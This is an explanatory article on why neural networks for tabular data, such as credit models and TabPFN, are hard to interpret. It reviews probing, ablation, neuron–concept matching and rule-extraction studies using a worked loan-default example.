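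Useless columns are part of the explanation. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when Grinsztajn and colleagues deleted up to half of the columns, starting with the least important, which suggests that many real tables contain a lot of irrelevant columns. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that, in the worst case, the number of training examples a rotationally invariant procedure needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Such a procedure has to recover the original axes before it can separate the irrelevant columns from the rest. Consistent with this, rotation reduced accuracy less when the researchers first removed the less important half of the columns.

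It is plausible that rotational invariance also makes features harder to name, but this is less certain than its effect on accuracy. A network with no initial preference for the columns will probably end up with neurons that put some weight on many of them, and such neurons are hard to name. But rotational invariance doesn't force a trained network to mix columns. If default depended only on utilisation, enough data could still push the weights towards that one column. The results for tables also concern only accuracy, whereas in the AlexNet experiment researchers rotated the hidden channels of a trained network and counted how many they could still name.

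Many newer networks are not fully invariant to rotation. Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that a learned transformation of each column, applied before the columns mix, breaks the invariance, and they suggest that this is an important reason such transformations improve accuracy. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced the first TabPFN model, reports that rotation affected the model less than it affected boosted trees. The model still did better on unrotated tables, so it made some use of the original axes.

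*RoFE* (2026) treats meaningful and arbitrary axes differently. It deals with tables in which some of the inputs are embeddings, long lists of numbers produced by another network. It applies four random rotations to the embeddings, leaving the ordinary table columns as they are, then makes a prediction with each rotation and averages the four. After a rotation, the variance of each new embedding column is a weighted average of the variances along the original axes, which spreads the information more evenly. This design doesn't test readability, but it reflects the same view, that keeping a column intact is worthwhile for something like income but not for a single number in an embedding.

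### No labelled stock of combinations

Network Dissection relied on a large set of labelled visual concepts, and there is barely any equivalent for tables. *TabCBM*, which introduces a network that explains its predictions through concepts, says it is the first to define a high-level concept in tabular data. Earlier work on concept-based explanations had focused on images and graphs.

Large collections of labels exist for the contents of tables. *A Survey on Semantics in Automated Data Science* (2022) reviews systems that match cells, columns or whole tables with entries in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. For example, a system might recognise that a column contains countries. The survey lists limited coverage as a key weakness, but even full coverage would not help with h2, because naming h2 means naming a relation between two columns.

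Pendyala and Choi work around the shortage by using conditions on the columns as concepts. A computer can then label every row automatically, and conditions can be joined, as in "the first column is positive and the second is negative". But joining them produces too many conditions. If a table has 20 columns and each value counts as high or low, there are 760 conditions on two columns, 9,120 on three and 496,128 on five. Few of these correspond to anything people have a word for. A researcher who tests all of them against a neuron will also find some good matches by chance.

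Medicine is an exception, because hospitals routinely assign diagnosis codes from an international classification. For *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) used these codes as ready-made concepts. They gave TabPFN the records of emergency patients and asked it to predict four outcomes, such as admission to hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. They then measured how strongly each neuron's activation was associated with each code. A neuron's selectivity for a code was that code's share of the neuron's total association score, so a selectivity of 1 would mean the neuron was associated with no other code.

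Most neurons matched no particular code. For each task, Knauer and Rodner selected the pair of neuron and code that best combined strong association with high selectivity. These pairs were statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. The highest selectivity among them, 0.73, was for a neuron matched with congenital malformations. When patients had that code, the columns most closely related to the neuron's activation were previous intensive-care admissions, heart rate and an underactive thyroid, so it would be risky to call the neuron a malformation detector.

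The significance tests assumed that the scores were independent, although the neurons are related to one another and so are the codes. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) instead shuffled the patients' codes many times to see what associations would arise by chance. It kept only codes that occurred at least 100 times, which left 660 codes at three levels of detail. In a newer version of TabPFN, fewer than 1% of neurons were both significantly associated with a specific code and selective for it.

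Labels are therefore not enough to name most single neurons. They may still be necessary, since the few names that the researchers proposed came from them. The test was also hard because the codes describe patients' diagnoses, while the network was predicting admissions and deaths, which did not directly require it to represent each diagnosis separately. The network may also represent some diagnoses along directions that span many neurons, which a search over single neurons would miss.

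### When the columns have no names

Some published tables don't identify their columns. Organisations that release fraud or trading data may hide the names to protect customers or commercial secrets. The practice also appears in general machine-learning research, where Grinsztajn and colleagues' selection rules allowed datasets with hidden column names as long as the columns clearly measured different kinds of things.

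Hiding the column names doesn't affect a model that reads only the values. The network could still learn a well-defined feature, but nobody outside the organisation could name it. A publisher who wanted more secrecy could also mix the columns. If the lender released p and q under the labels V1 and V2, then h2 would equal 1.41 × V1 whenever V1 is positive. An outsider still couldn't say what h2 measured, even though it would depend on a single column. The lender's own analysts could, so hidden names explain some failures in public research but not the trouble a bank has interpreting its own model.

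Most tables have column names, which gives them an advantage over images. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that concepts for vision models require external datasets, while the attributes in a table can often serve as concepts directly. Unlike a single pixel, which means almost nothing, a column such as "missed payments" already has a meaning, and an analyst can look up its value for every row. A linear model has one weight per column, so the column names are enough to label its weights.

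A table's inputs are easier to interpret than a photograph's, and this advantage extends a little way into a neural network. The neuron h1 adds utilisation and missed payments and subtracts account age, so "overstretched new borrower" is a reasonable first guess at its meaning. Guessing becomes harder as a neuron draws on more columns, and harder still in later layers, where the inputs are other neurons.

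### Do varied training data produce readable features?

The causes so far are specific to tables, but another possible cause, too little variety in the training data, would apply to images as well. According to the diversity hypothesis, which interpretability researchers proposed in 2020, readable features tend to form if and only if the training data are varied enough at the same level of abstraction as the features. For example, a network that sees objects in many arrangements may develop object detectors even if the objects always look the same. The proposed reason is that a network trained on few distinct examples can memorise them, so it does not need to learn anything more general.

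The team tested this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, saws and lava to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could control how many different levels a network trained on. They trained two networks at each of seven training-set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. They then picked out eight features from one hidden layer of each network, using a mathematical summary of the layer's channels. Without knowing how many levels the network had trained on, two researchers judged whether each feature consistently responded to the same kind of object and had a sensible effect on the predicted chance of success.

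The averages over the two networks, and for readability also over the two raters, were as follows:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on. Those trained on few levels had apparently memorised them, and in a network trained on 100 levels the features tended to focus on irrelevant background objects.

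The readable features also affected play. When the team edited a well-trained network's weights to remove its saw feature, the share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies hardly changed. The original network lost about 32% of levels to saws when the saws were invisible, so it must also have had other ways of detecting them.

The researchers called the readability results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, because memorisation left visible signs. The team also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which can bias the result. The raters disagreed most at the low end, scoring networks trained on 100 levels anywhere from 4% to 53%. The rise from about 15% to 85% is still too large to be explained by these problems alone, but the precise figures deserve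 little weight.

Other results from the same project complicate the hypothesis. Feature visualisation, which worked well on photograph classifiers, produced only featureless clouds of colour for CoinRun networks, even after the team made the game's graphics more varied. The team got readable features by using real game images that activated the network. They suspected that the game requires so little visual skill that a network can succeed by detecting small configurations of pixels. If so, variety helps only when the task requires the network to handle it.

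Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, found a clearer failure in the same game. Filan's networks predicted the reward from two successive images instead of playing. The reward was 10 when the player reached the coin and 0 otherwise. The data came from 9,925 games on randomly generated levels. On held-out data, the two main networks had average squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038, against 0.92 for always guessing the mean.

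Even so, probes could not accurately read off the distance between the player and the coin. Filan also gave the networks pairs of images of random coloured dots. One network predicted an average reward of 7.3 for them and the other predicted 40.1, four times the highest reward in the game. Images optimised to produce a high predicted reward also looked like random pixels, though this is weaker evidence, since the same kind of search had failed on networks that did have readable features. The results suggest that randomly generated levels and accurate predictions are not enough to produce the features a person would expect.

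Evidence from image models supports the same conclusion. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared networks trained on about 1 million images with similar networks trained on 400 million. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers on the common test, in which they chose between two new images. The nine models showed no practically important differences in interpretability, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

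This result counts against the simple expectation that a larger dataset will make a network easier to interpret, but it doesn't decisively refute the diversity hypothesis. A larger set of images isn't necessarily more varied in the relevant way, and a million photographs may already be past the point where extra variety helps, as 30,000 levels seem to be in CoinRun. People can also beat chance on this kind of test without understanding the unit.

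These experiments used games and photographs, so applying the hypothesis to tables is an inference, though a reasonable one for an ordinary credit model. A lender's table may describe only a few thousand people, all of whom had passed the lender's checks, and a network can predict well on such data without learning anything general. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could train the same network design on increasingly varied sets of borrowers, then have raters judge how easy each network's neurons are to interpret without knowing which set it was trained on.

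Tabular foundation models are a harder case for the hypothesis, since they train on enormous numbers of different tables. If variety were enough, their neurons should be readable, but the search by Knauer and colleagues found a specific diagnosis for fewer than 1% of them. Diagnoses may have been the wrong thing to look for, though. The readable features in CoinRun were objects, and the game varied how objects were arranged. The synthetic tables that TabPFN learns from vary in how the columns relate to one another and to the label. If the hypothesis carries over, TabPFN's readable features should concern these relations, such as whether a column is informative or whether two columns have to be added together, rather than heart failure or overdue loans.

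## What has been found inside tabular foundation models?

Most research on the internals of tabular foundation models dates from late 2025 and 2026, and most of it concerns TabPFN. Researchers can read several quantities from TabPFN's activations, and they know a fair amount about which parts of the model a prediction depends on. They have found very few neurons with a clear meaning, partly because of how the model works.

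### Attention across rows and across columns

TabPFN v2 groups a table's feature columns in pairs and represents each row's values in a pair as a list of 192 numbers. TabPFN-2.5 groups the columns in threes. Each row's label also gets a list, with a placeholder for the label to be predicted. In TabPFN v2, the lists pass through 12 layers, each of which applies two kinds of attention.

In the loan table, attention across columns updates a borrower's utilisation cell with information from the cells for missed payments, account age and the label in the same row. Attention across rows updates a new applicant's cell with information from past borrowers' cells in the same column. After the last layer, a small output network turns the applicant's label cell into a prediction.

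Attention first computes a score for each pair of cells from learned summaries of the two. Suppose an applicant's label cell has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with those of three past borrowers. The model raises e to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total to get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The applicant's cell receives information from the three borrowers' cells in those proportions. If the cells contained only labels, and the first borrower defaulted while the other two repaid, the result would be a 67% chance of default. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and each scores pairs in its own way.

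TabPFN receives a set of labelled rows, called the context, and all its activations for a new row depend on them, unlike a curve detector in an image model, whose activation depends only on the photograph. The same loan applicant produces different activations when the context contains a different lender's past borrowers, so a description of what a neuron detects has to hold across contexts as well as across rows.

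According to Prior Labs, versions 2.5 and 2.6 share this design, but it required too many computing resources on large tables, so TabPFN-3 does not use it. Findings about the earlier versions may therefore not apply to TabPFN-3.

Studies of these models produce three kinds of results. A quantity is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. A component, such as a layer or a head, is causal if changing it changes the prediction. A feature is nameable if its activation matches a concept, including on rows not used to choose the name. A decodable quantity may have no effect on the prediction, and people may have no word for what a causal component does.

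*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, by researchers at Morgan Stanley, gives an example of information that can still be decoded after the network can no longer use it. When the researchers skipped part of TabPFN v2's first layer, a probe trained on the intact model lost 37.6 percentage points of accuracy at reading a row's class. A new probe trained on the damaged activations still did better than chance, so some of the information had survived in a changed form.

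### What probes can read

Aviral Gupta and colleagues gave TabPFN v2 tables generated from known formulas and trained probes to recover parts of each formula. For the formula z = αx + βy, the probe had to recover the coefficients α and β. They made many tables with different coefficients, ran TabPFN separately on each, and trained the probe on the pooled activations. It did badly even on its training data.

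They then merged the tables into one and added a "switch" column to indicate which coefficients applied to each row. Within this single context, probes recovered the coefficients well, with a sharp improvement at layer 6.

However, the switch column gives the probe a shortcut. The researchers withheld the switch's activations from the probe, but attention across columns can copy the switch's value into the other cells. A probe could then identify that value and return the coefficients it has learned to associate with it. Gupta and colleagues think their probes probably relied on such dataset-specific signatures. A stricter test would use pairs of coefficients absent from the probe's training data.

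If TabPFN had a stable feature for α, one direction would track α in every context, and the pooled probe should have worked. The probe's failure is weak evidence against such a feature. Each table supplied only one training example, the joined activations of all its rows. A table of 100 rows with three cells each would give 57,600 numbers. Unless there were more than 57,600 tables, a linear probe should usually be able to fit its training data exactly, so the poor result may come from a problem with training the probe.

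Other work suggests that some information has a common form across tables. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) describes a decoder that recovers causal graphs (diagrams of which variables cause which others) from TabPFN v2's activations. The decoder works mainly from the middle layers and needs no separate tuning for each table. Because it is a trained network with its own attention, it may compute some of the causal structure itself. Even so, it probably could not work across tables if TabPFN represented everything differently in each one.

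In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues used the formula z = a·b + c. A linear probe recovered the product a·b well from TabPFN's middle layers and less well from later ones. They concluded that the model computes the product first and then adds c.

A simpler explanation is that the probe obtains a·b by subtracting c from z, since a·b equals z − c. Gupta and colleagues also found that probes could read both the answer z and the input c from the label cell by layer 5, and a linear probe that can read two quantities from the same activations can also read their difference. For example, if z is 7 and c is 1, the probe can obtain 6 without the model multiplying 2 by 3 as a separate step.

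The study also reports no comparison with an untrained network, so it's unclear how much of the probe's success came from the network's training. Even with random weights, a network with bends like those in h1 and h2 turns a and b into hundreds of different mixtures, which a linear probe can often combine into a fair approximation of a·b. Larger probes scored lower. The researchers took this as a sign that the encoding is linear, but overfitting is a more likely cause because a larger probe can represent anything a linear one can.

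A probe could read the answer from TabPFN by layer 5, but the model's own output stage gave the right answer only from about layer 8. The answer was therefore decodable before it was in the form the model uses to make predictions.

### Is there a neuron for transport accidents?

The search by Knauer and Rodner for neurons that match diagnosis codes covered 12 layers of 192 neurons, or 2,304 in total. They measured the association between a neuron and a code by mutual information, which is zero when knowing the activation doesn't help to guess whether a patient has the code. They then turned the association into a score called surprisal:

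surprisal = −ln(share of neurons with at least as strong an association with this code)

The neuron most strongly associated with a code has a surprisal of −ln(1/2304) = 7.74. It gets this score however weak the association is, since some neuron always comes first. A neuron's selectivity for a code is that code's share of the neuron's total surprisal. The best pair for each task was as follows:

| Prediction | Neuron | Code | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
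|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | 113, layer 12 | congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | 49, layer 8 | transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | 78, layer 9 | transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | 62, layer 1 | transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Neuron 49 has the most appealing interpretation. Among patients with the transport accident code, the neuron's activation was most closely related to the columns for hospital stays in the past three months, oxygen saturation and a triage score for urgency. Knauer and Rodner suggested that the neuron may encode signs of a chest injury from an accident, which would usually require admission.

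There is little evidence for this interpretation. The search picked the best of tens of thousands of pairs, and the researchers then looked for a meaning that would fit the columns. One of the three columns, recent hospital stays, has no obvious connection with a crash. A surprisal of 5.80 also means that neuron 49 ranked only seventh for transport accidents.

The neuron's selectivity is high largely because its associations with other codes are so weak. The two scores imply that its surprisals for all codes add up to about 9.4, of which 3.6 comes from codes other than transport accidents. That averages about 0.2 for each of the roughly twenty other broad categories, which is weaker than the association of around four-fifths of the network's neurons. The transport accidents code also ranked first in three of the four tasks, each time for a different neuron, which looks more like a quirk of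 the code or the scoring than three separate accident detectors.

The follow-up with ConceptTracer gives another reason for doubt. Knauer and colleagues repeated the four tasks on a newer, 24-layer TabPFN and removed patients who appeared in both the training and test data. The best pairs now involved heart failure, depressive episodes, cancers and several other codes, but not transport accidents or congenital malformations. This wasn't an exact replication, because the model, scores and set of codes had all changed, but a name that holds under only one combination of these is of little use.

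Some of the new matches are more believable, though they may partly reflect what the table already contains. Neuron 145 in layer 22 matched diseases of the circulatory system, and two of the four columns most closely related to the neuron recorded abnormal heart rhythms and high blood pressure. Neuron 162 in layer 0 matched a group of fluid and electrolyte disorders, for which the table has a column. The neuron was less strongly associated with another diagnosis covered by that column, so it may do more than copy it.

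Neither study ablated the neurons it named. A fair test of the chest-injury interpretation would require predictions made in advance. For example, neuron 49 should respond more to accident patients with chest injuries than to those without, and ablating it should lower the predicted chance of admission for those with chest injuries.

### Which parts does a prediction depend on?

Some researchers have intervened on the model directly. Atharva Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied the regression version of TabPFN-2.5, which has 18 layers, numbered from 0, with three heads for attention across columns. They used two artificial tasks, a·b + c and the square of the sum of 50 columns. Ablating one head at a time in each layer had these maximum effects, in standard deviations:

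| Head | a·b + c | Square of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

Head 2 had the largest effect on both tasks. Its most important layer was layer 0, the first, on the first task and layer 16, the second-last, on the second. Layer 0 still mattered on the second task, where ablating head 2 at that layer had an effect of 0.066, almost as large as at layer 16. The researchers tentatively suggest that the difference comes from the tasks' complexity, but two tasks are too few to tell.

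Activation patching, which copies activations from a run with unaltered inputs into a run with altered inputs, gave a different ranking. On a·b + c, copying head 2 had its largest effect, 0.228 standard deviations, at layer 6, and copying head 0 at layer 13 had an equally large effect. Copying the entire state of any layer restored about 100% of the prediction, but this doesn't help locate the computation, because everything after that layer then necessarily runs as it did with the unaltered inputs.

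A picture of attention weights can also mislead about how much a head matters. At layer 0, head 0 concentrated its attention on a few cells about as narrowly as head 2, but ablating head 0 had almost no effect.

The study's results for individual columns are harder to trust. Ablating the cells labelled a, b and c changed the prediction by up to 37%, 39% and 1%. But according to the study, TabPFN-2.5 expands the three columns to seven by adding transformed copies and a "fingerprint" column, then groups them in threes. If so, no group could contain a, b or c alone. The group labelled c might contain only the fingerprint, which would explain why ablating it barely changed the prediction.

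The Morgan Stanley researchers found stronger causal evidence, using 49 classification datasets. In TabPFN v2, attention across rows becomes sharply concentrated at layer 9 of 12, also counting from 0. They used that layer's attention weights to take a vote among the labelled rows, and the resulting probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. When they made the weights equal, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about what always choosing the most common class would achieve.

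Another model, TabICLv2, can reach similar accuracy in a different way. Its predictions are close to those made by averaging the activations for each class and choosing the class with the nearest average. This simple rule scored 0.854, compared with 0.864 for the full model. A vote based on attention scored only 0.470 on TabICLv2.

Layer 9 of TabPFN v2 can therefore be described as roughly taking a vote among similar rows. This describes a step in a procedure but doesn't identify any property of a loan applicant, and the model's learned measure of similarity remains unnamed. The researchers caution that their rules describe how the models behave and may not match the internal computation.

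Redundancy between layers makes causal results harder to interpret. *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (2025) examined whether three tabular models use all their layers. In *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger skipped, repeated and swapped layers in six models. Skipping an early layer generally did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late layer did little, and the layers after it often compensated.

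A component can therefore be important and still have a small effect when ablated, so the effects in the table above may underestimate the components' importance. Skipping late layers did little harm, but equalising the attention weights at layer 9 did severe harm, possibly because skipping a layer only removes its contribution, whereas equal weights pass a misleading one to later layers.

Balef and colleagues also trained a small model with a single layer that runs six times in a row. It performed almost as well as a model with six different layers and had only 20% of the parameters. A single layer that ran once did clearly worse. The same neurons take part in every step of the repeated layer, so a neuron can't be assigned to one stage of the computation. The experiment used a model much weaker than TabPFN-2.5, and the result may not carry over to larger models.

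### Is the task stored as a direction?

Researchers can often change a language model's behavior by adding a fixed direction to its activations, a technique called steering. Atharva Gupta and colleagues tested whether steering also works in TabPFN by looking for a direction that represents multiplying two columns. They averaged the layer 0 activations for tables generated by a·b + c, then subtracted the average when b was set to zero. Adding multiples of this difference to the activations for new rows improved the error by 0.0%, and random directions did no better.

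Their explanation is that TabPFN's weights contain only a general method of learning from a table. The model has to work out the particular task again for each table, and it represents that task in the pattern of attention between the new row and the context. A language model, by contrast, can keep a reusable direction for a task such as translation because it encountered that task in training. If this is right, TabPFN has no fixed multiplication direction for researchers to find.

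The explanation is plausible and fits the failure of the pooled probe, but this experiment is a weak test of it. The values of a and b were centred on zero, so a·b was positive for about half the rows and negative for the rest. Even if TabPFN had a direction that tracked a·b perfectly, averaging over rows would have cancelled it out, and the difference did shrink about 300-fold when the researchers averaged it. They could still have found a direction that marks a table as involving multiplication, since it would be the same for every row. But they tried only one task, and the reported test was at the first layer, where the model may not yet represent the task.

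A fixed correction to a model's activations can carry over to new rows of the same table. Zeldes (2026), in *Closing the Context Gap*, gave TabPFN-3 and Google's TabFM only some of the labelled rows. For each table, Zeldes fitted a linear correction that moved the last layer's activations towards those the model produces with all the rows. With 10% of the rows, the correction recovered a median of 48% of the lost performance for TabPFN-3 and 45% for TabFM, across 38 datasets. Five datasets showed no average gain for either model, including one on credit-card default and one on company bankruptcy.

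This counts against any general claim that simple changes to the activations of tabular foundation models fail on new rows, although the correction was more flexible than a single direction because it varied with the row's activations. The result is still consistent with the idea that the task depends on the context, because each table needed its own correction.

### How one label changes the influence of others

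If the task is in the attention to the context, the simplest possibility is that the model gives each labelled row a weight based on its columns and then adds up the weighted labels:

prediction = b + w1·y1 + w2·y2 + ... + wn·yn

The weights would then completely explain how the model uses its examples. *The Standardization Trap* (Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan, 2026) tested whether the weights stay fixed when the labels change. The paper uses house prices to show how one label could change the influence of another. A model predicting a house's price from nearby sales could discount one unusually high price, but give it more weight if other nearby houses were expensive too.

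Calculating how the influence of each label changes as the other labels vary is an obvious test, but it can give a false result because the software standardises the labels before the network receives them. Prices of 100, 200 and 300 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and for any three different prices the squares of the standardised values add up to 3. Suppose a network computes a fixed weighted sum plus 5 × (sum of squares − 3). The extra term is zero for every input the network can receive, yet the calculation would show the labels' influence changing. Nguyen and colleagues derived a corrected test that is unaffected by such terms.

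They applied it to five models, including TabPFN-2.6 and TabPFN-3, on four regression datasets. Labels affected one another's influence in every case. On average, 63% of the measured departure from fixed weights could not have come from a model that transforms each label separately. They also compared trained models with untrained copies, a control missing from the probing study. On two of the datasets, that share was at least 29% for trained models and at most 3.4% for untrained copies, so training must have produced most of the effect.

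Most of the interaction came through attention scores. It fell by 85% on average when Nguyen and colleagues excluded the labels' effect on these scores from their calculation. This supports the view that the task depends on attention to the context. But the exclusion didn't change the predictions, so it doesn't show that the interaction makes them more accurate.

Fixed weights are still a useful approximation: they explained a median of 72% of the variation in predictions when the researchers drew new labels from the same task. The result is also compatible with a vote at layer 9 of TabPFN v2, because earlier layers combine information from the labels before the model computes the voting weights. For a lender, the result means that correcting one past borrower's label can change how much weight the model gives the others.

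### Informative columns

The best candidate so far for a nameable feature describes columns rather than applicants. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), researchers gave TabPFN an artificial table with two informative columns and several columns of random numbers. In the last layer, the activations for the informative columns formed clusters separate from those for the random ones. People already have the concept of an informative column, and it is the kind of feature the diversity hypothesis would predict.

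There is also some causal evidence. *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports experiments that weakened TabPFN v2's activations for groups of columns in artificial tables with 10 or 20 columns. When only some columns affected the label, weakening their activations typically changed the prediction more than weakening those of the irrelevant columns.

In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) steered TabPFN v2 by increasing the attention scores between the label cell and the columns that a causal graph marked as relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.011 on artificial data whose distribution changed between training and testing. (The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) A random graph brought no gain. The method also brought no material gain on two groups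 of patients with spinal cord injuries once the researchers had narrowed the tables to relevant columns.

On artificial tables, researchers can decode a column's relevance from TabPFN's activations, and changing how the model handles relevant columns affects its predictions. They have not yet shown that a single neuron or direction tracks relevance in every table. If they did, a lender could use the activations to see which columns matter, but feature attribution already estimates this without examining the model's internals. The lender would still not know what TabPFN represents about a particular borrower.

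## Can hidden features be turned into rules a person can read?

A researcher can describe a neuron with an if-then rule about the columns instead of matching it to a concept. Anyone who knows the table can read a rule such as "utilisation above 2 and account age below −0.5", but it is harder to show that the rule describes what the network computes.

Some researchers train a network without restrictions and then learn rules that describe its hidden features. The credit-scoring company FICO instead limits each neuron to a few columns during training, so there is less to describe.

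### Early rule extraction

Credit scoring was an early use of rule extraction, as in *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, 2003). *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* compares four methods on three real credit datasets and reports that three of the methods produced concise rules or trees that predicted well.

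*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) classifies rule-extraction methods by whether they use the network's internal structure. Pedagogical methods fit rules only to the network's inputs and outputs, producing a surrogate model. Decompositional methods find rules for the hidden units and join them, and eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

A decompositional method might start with a rule such as "if h1 is above 3 and h2 is below 1, predict default". It then replaces each condition on a neuron with rules about the previous layer, and repeats this until the rules refer only to input columns.

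The number of rules can grow very quickly. Suppose four alternative rules, each with three conditions, can replace any condition on a neuron. A rule with three conditions then becomes 4³ = 64 rules with nine conditions each. One layer further back, each of those 64 rules becomes 4⁹ = 262,144 rules, for a total of nearly 17 million before the program removes duplicates and contradictions.

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes this problem but also reports that some layers have highly explainable rules. According to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), researchers designed most of the methods for networks with at most three hidden layers.

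### How XNNTab works

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, avoid this growth by learning rules that lead directly from the columns to features of the last hidden layer. Because a single neuron may mix several features, they first re-express the layer with a sparse autoencoder. Each unit in the autoencoder's hidden layer is a dictionary item. They build the model, XNNTab, in four steps:

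1. Train an ordinary network. If h is the list of activations in its last hidden layer, the network's output scores are W·h, where W is a table of weights.
2. Train the autoencoder to reproduce h. It computes the dictionary items as s = max(0, M·h + b) and the reconstruction as ĥ = Mᵀ·s. The same weights M serve both purposes, and a penalty on s keeps many items at or near zero.
3. Freeze everything except W, and retrain W to predict from ĥ instead of h.
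4. Merge the last two stages. Both are linear, so W·ĥ = W·Mᵀ·s, and a single table of weights W′ = W·Mᵀ can replace them.

The loan network shows why merging changes nothing. Suppose a dictionary has two items, 0.8·h1 + 0.6·h2 and 0.6·h1 − 0.8·h2. For the applicant with h1 = 4 and h2 = 1, the items are 3.8 and 1.6, and they reproduce the two activations exactly. The output weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and −0.1, and the log-odds are still −2 + 0.7 × 3.8 − 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.5.

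The merged model still doesn't describe its items in words. To describe an item, Elhadri and colleagues collect the training rows that activate it strongly, then use the program Skope-rules to find short rules that separate those rows from the rest. They require 100% precision, so every training row that satisfies a rule must activate the item strongly. They keep the rule with the highest coverage, the share of strongly activating rows that satisfy it. The program discards rules with coverage below 20%.

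One of their tables is Adult, which has census data on 48,842 people. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Some of the rules were as follows:

| Item | Rule | Rows that activate it strongly | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | not married, education level below 13, capital gain at most 8,028 | 15,294 | 76% |
| 9 | not married, aged 37 or under, education level below 12 | 11,968 | 61% |
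| 8 | not married, aged 34 or under, education level below 12 | 11,634 | 56% |
| 63 | female, aged 18 or under, works at most 24 hours a week | 978 | 24% |
| 18 | capital gain above 26,532, not recorded as "other relative" | 226 | 82% |

### Accuracy

Elhadri and colleagues measured performance by macro F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1.

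| Dataset | XNNTab | Plain network | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 |
| Churn (bank customers who leave) | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 |
| German credit | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 |
| Spambase (junk email) | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 |

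XNNTab scored within 0.008 of the plain network on all of these tables and on the two others in the study, so inserting the dictionary reduced accuracy very little. Boosted trees were clearly better on Covertype.

The German credit result is weak evidence about lending, because the table has only 1,000 rows and each test used about 200 of them. The standard deviations in the study reached 0.032, twice the gap between XNNTab and boosted trees. Logistic regression did as well as XNNTab on this dataset, using one weight per column and no dictionary.

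### Is the model fully interpretable?

Elhadri and colleagues call XNNTab fully interpretable because each prediction is a weighted sum of hidden features that have rules. The sum is exact, but it adds up the features' activations, which the rules only partly describe. They also measured accuracy using the activations, and don't report how well the model would predict if the rules replaced the activations.

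The loan network shows how a perfectly precise rule can miss much of what activates an item. When both neurons are active, the first dictionary item is

0.8·(u + m − a) + 0.6·(u − m) = 1.4u + 0.2m − 0.8a

Suppose "strongly active" means above 3. The rule "u above 2 and a below −0.5" has perfect precision, since every applicant who satisfies it scores at least 3.1, even with no missed payments (m = −0.33). But the rule misses the applicant (2.5, 0, 0), who scores 3.5 with an account of average age, and (1.8, 0, −1), who scores 3.3 with utilisation below 2. In the item, very high utilisation can make up for an older account, while the rule has a separate cut-off for each column. To admit only applicants who score above 3, such a rule has to stay well inside the range of those who do.

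Low coverage is therefore a serious problem for naming features. Item 63 looks like a detector for teenage girls with part-time jobs, but 742 of the 978 people who activate it strongly don't fit that description. They may be boys, slightly older, or have something else in common. Fitting the rule is enough to activate the item strongly, at least in the training data, but the rule doesn't explain why the other 742 people activate it too.

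Requiring rules to be perfectly precise may also add misleading conditions. One rule requires a capital gain above 19,266, more than 27 hours of work a week and an occupation other than farming or fishing. The occupation condition may be there only to exclude a few exceptions, in which case it would be wrong to conclude that the hidden feature responds to occupation.

A rule is also either true or false, but the model uses the size of the activation. The applicants (2.1, 0, −0.6) and (3, 0, −2) both satisfy the loan rule, but the first item adds about 2.4 to the first applicant's log-odds and 4.1 to the second's.

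Even with perfect rules, a person would have a lot to read. An average decision involves 29 active items on Adult, 19 on German credit and 115 on Covertype. These counts appear to leave out items below the activation threshold, which still contribute to the sum. A Spambase decision involves only about three, but from a dictionary of just ten.

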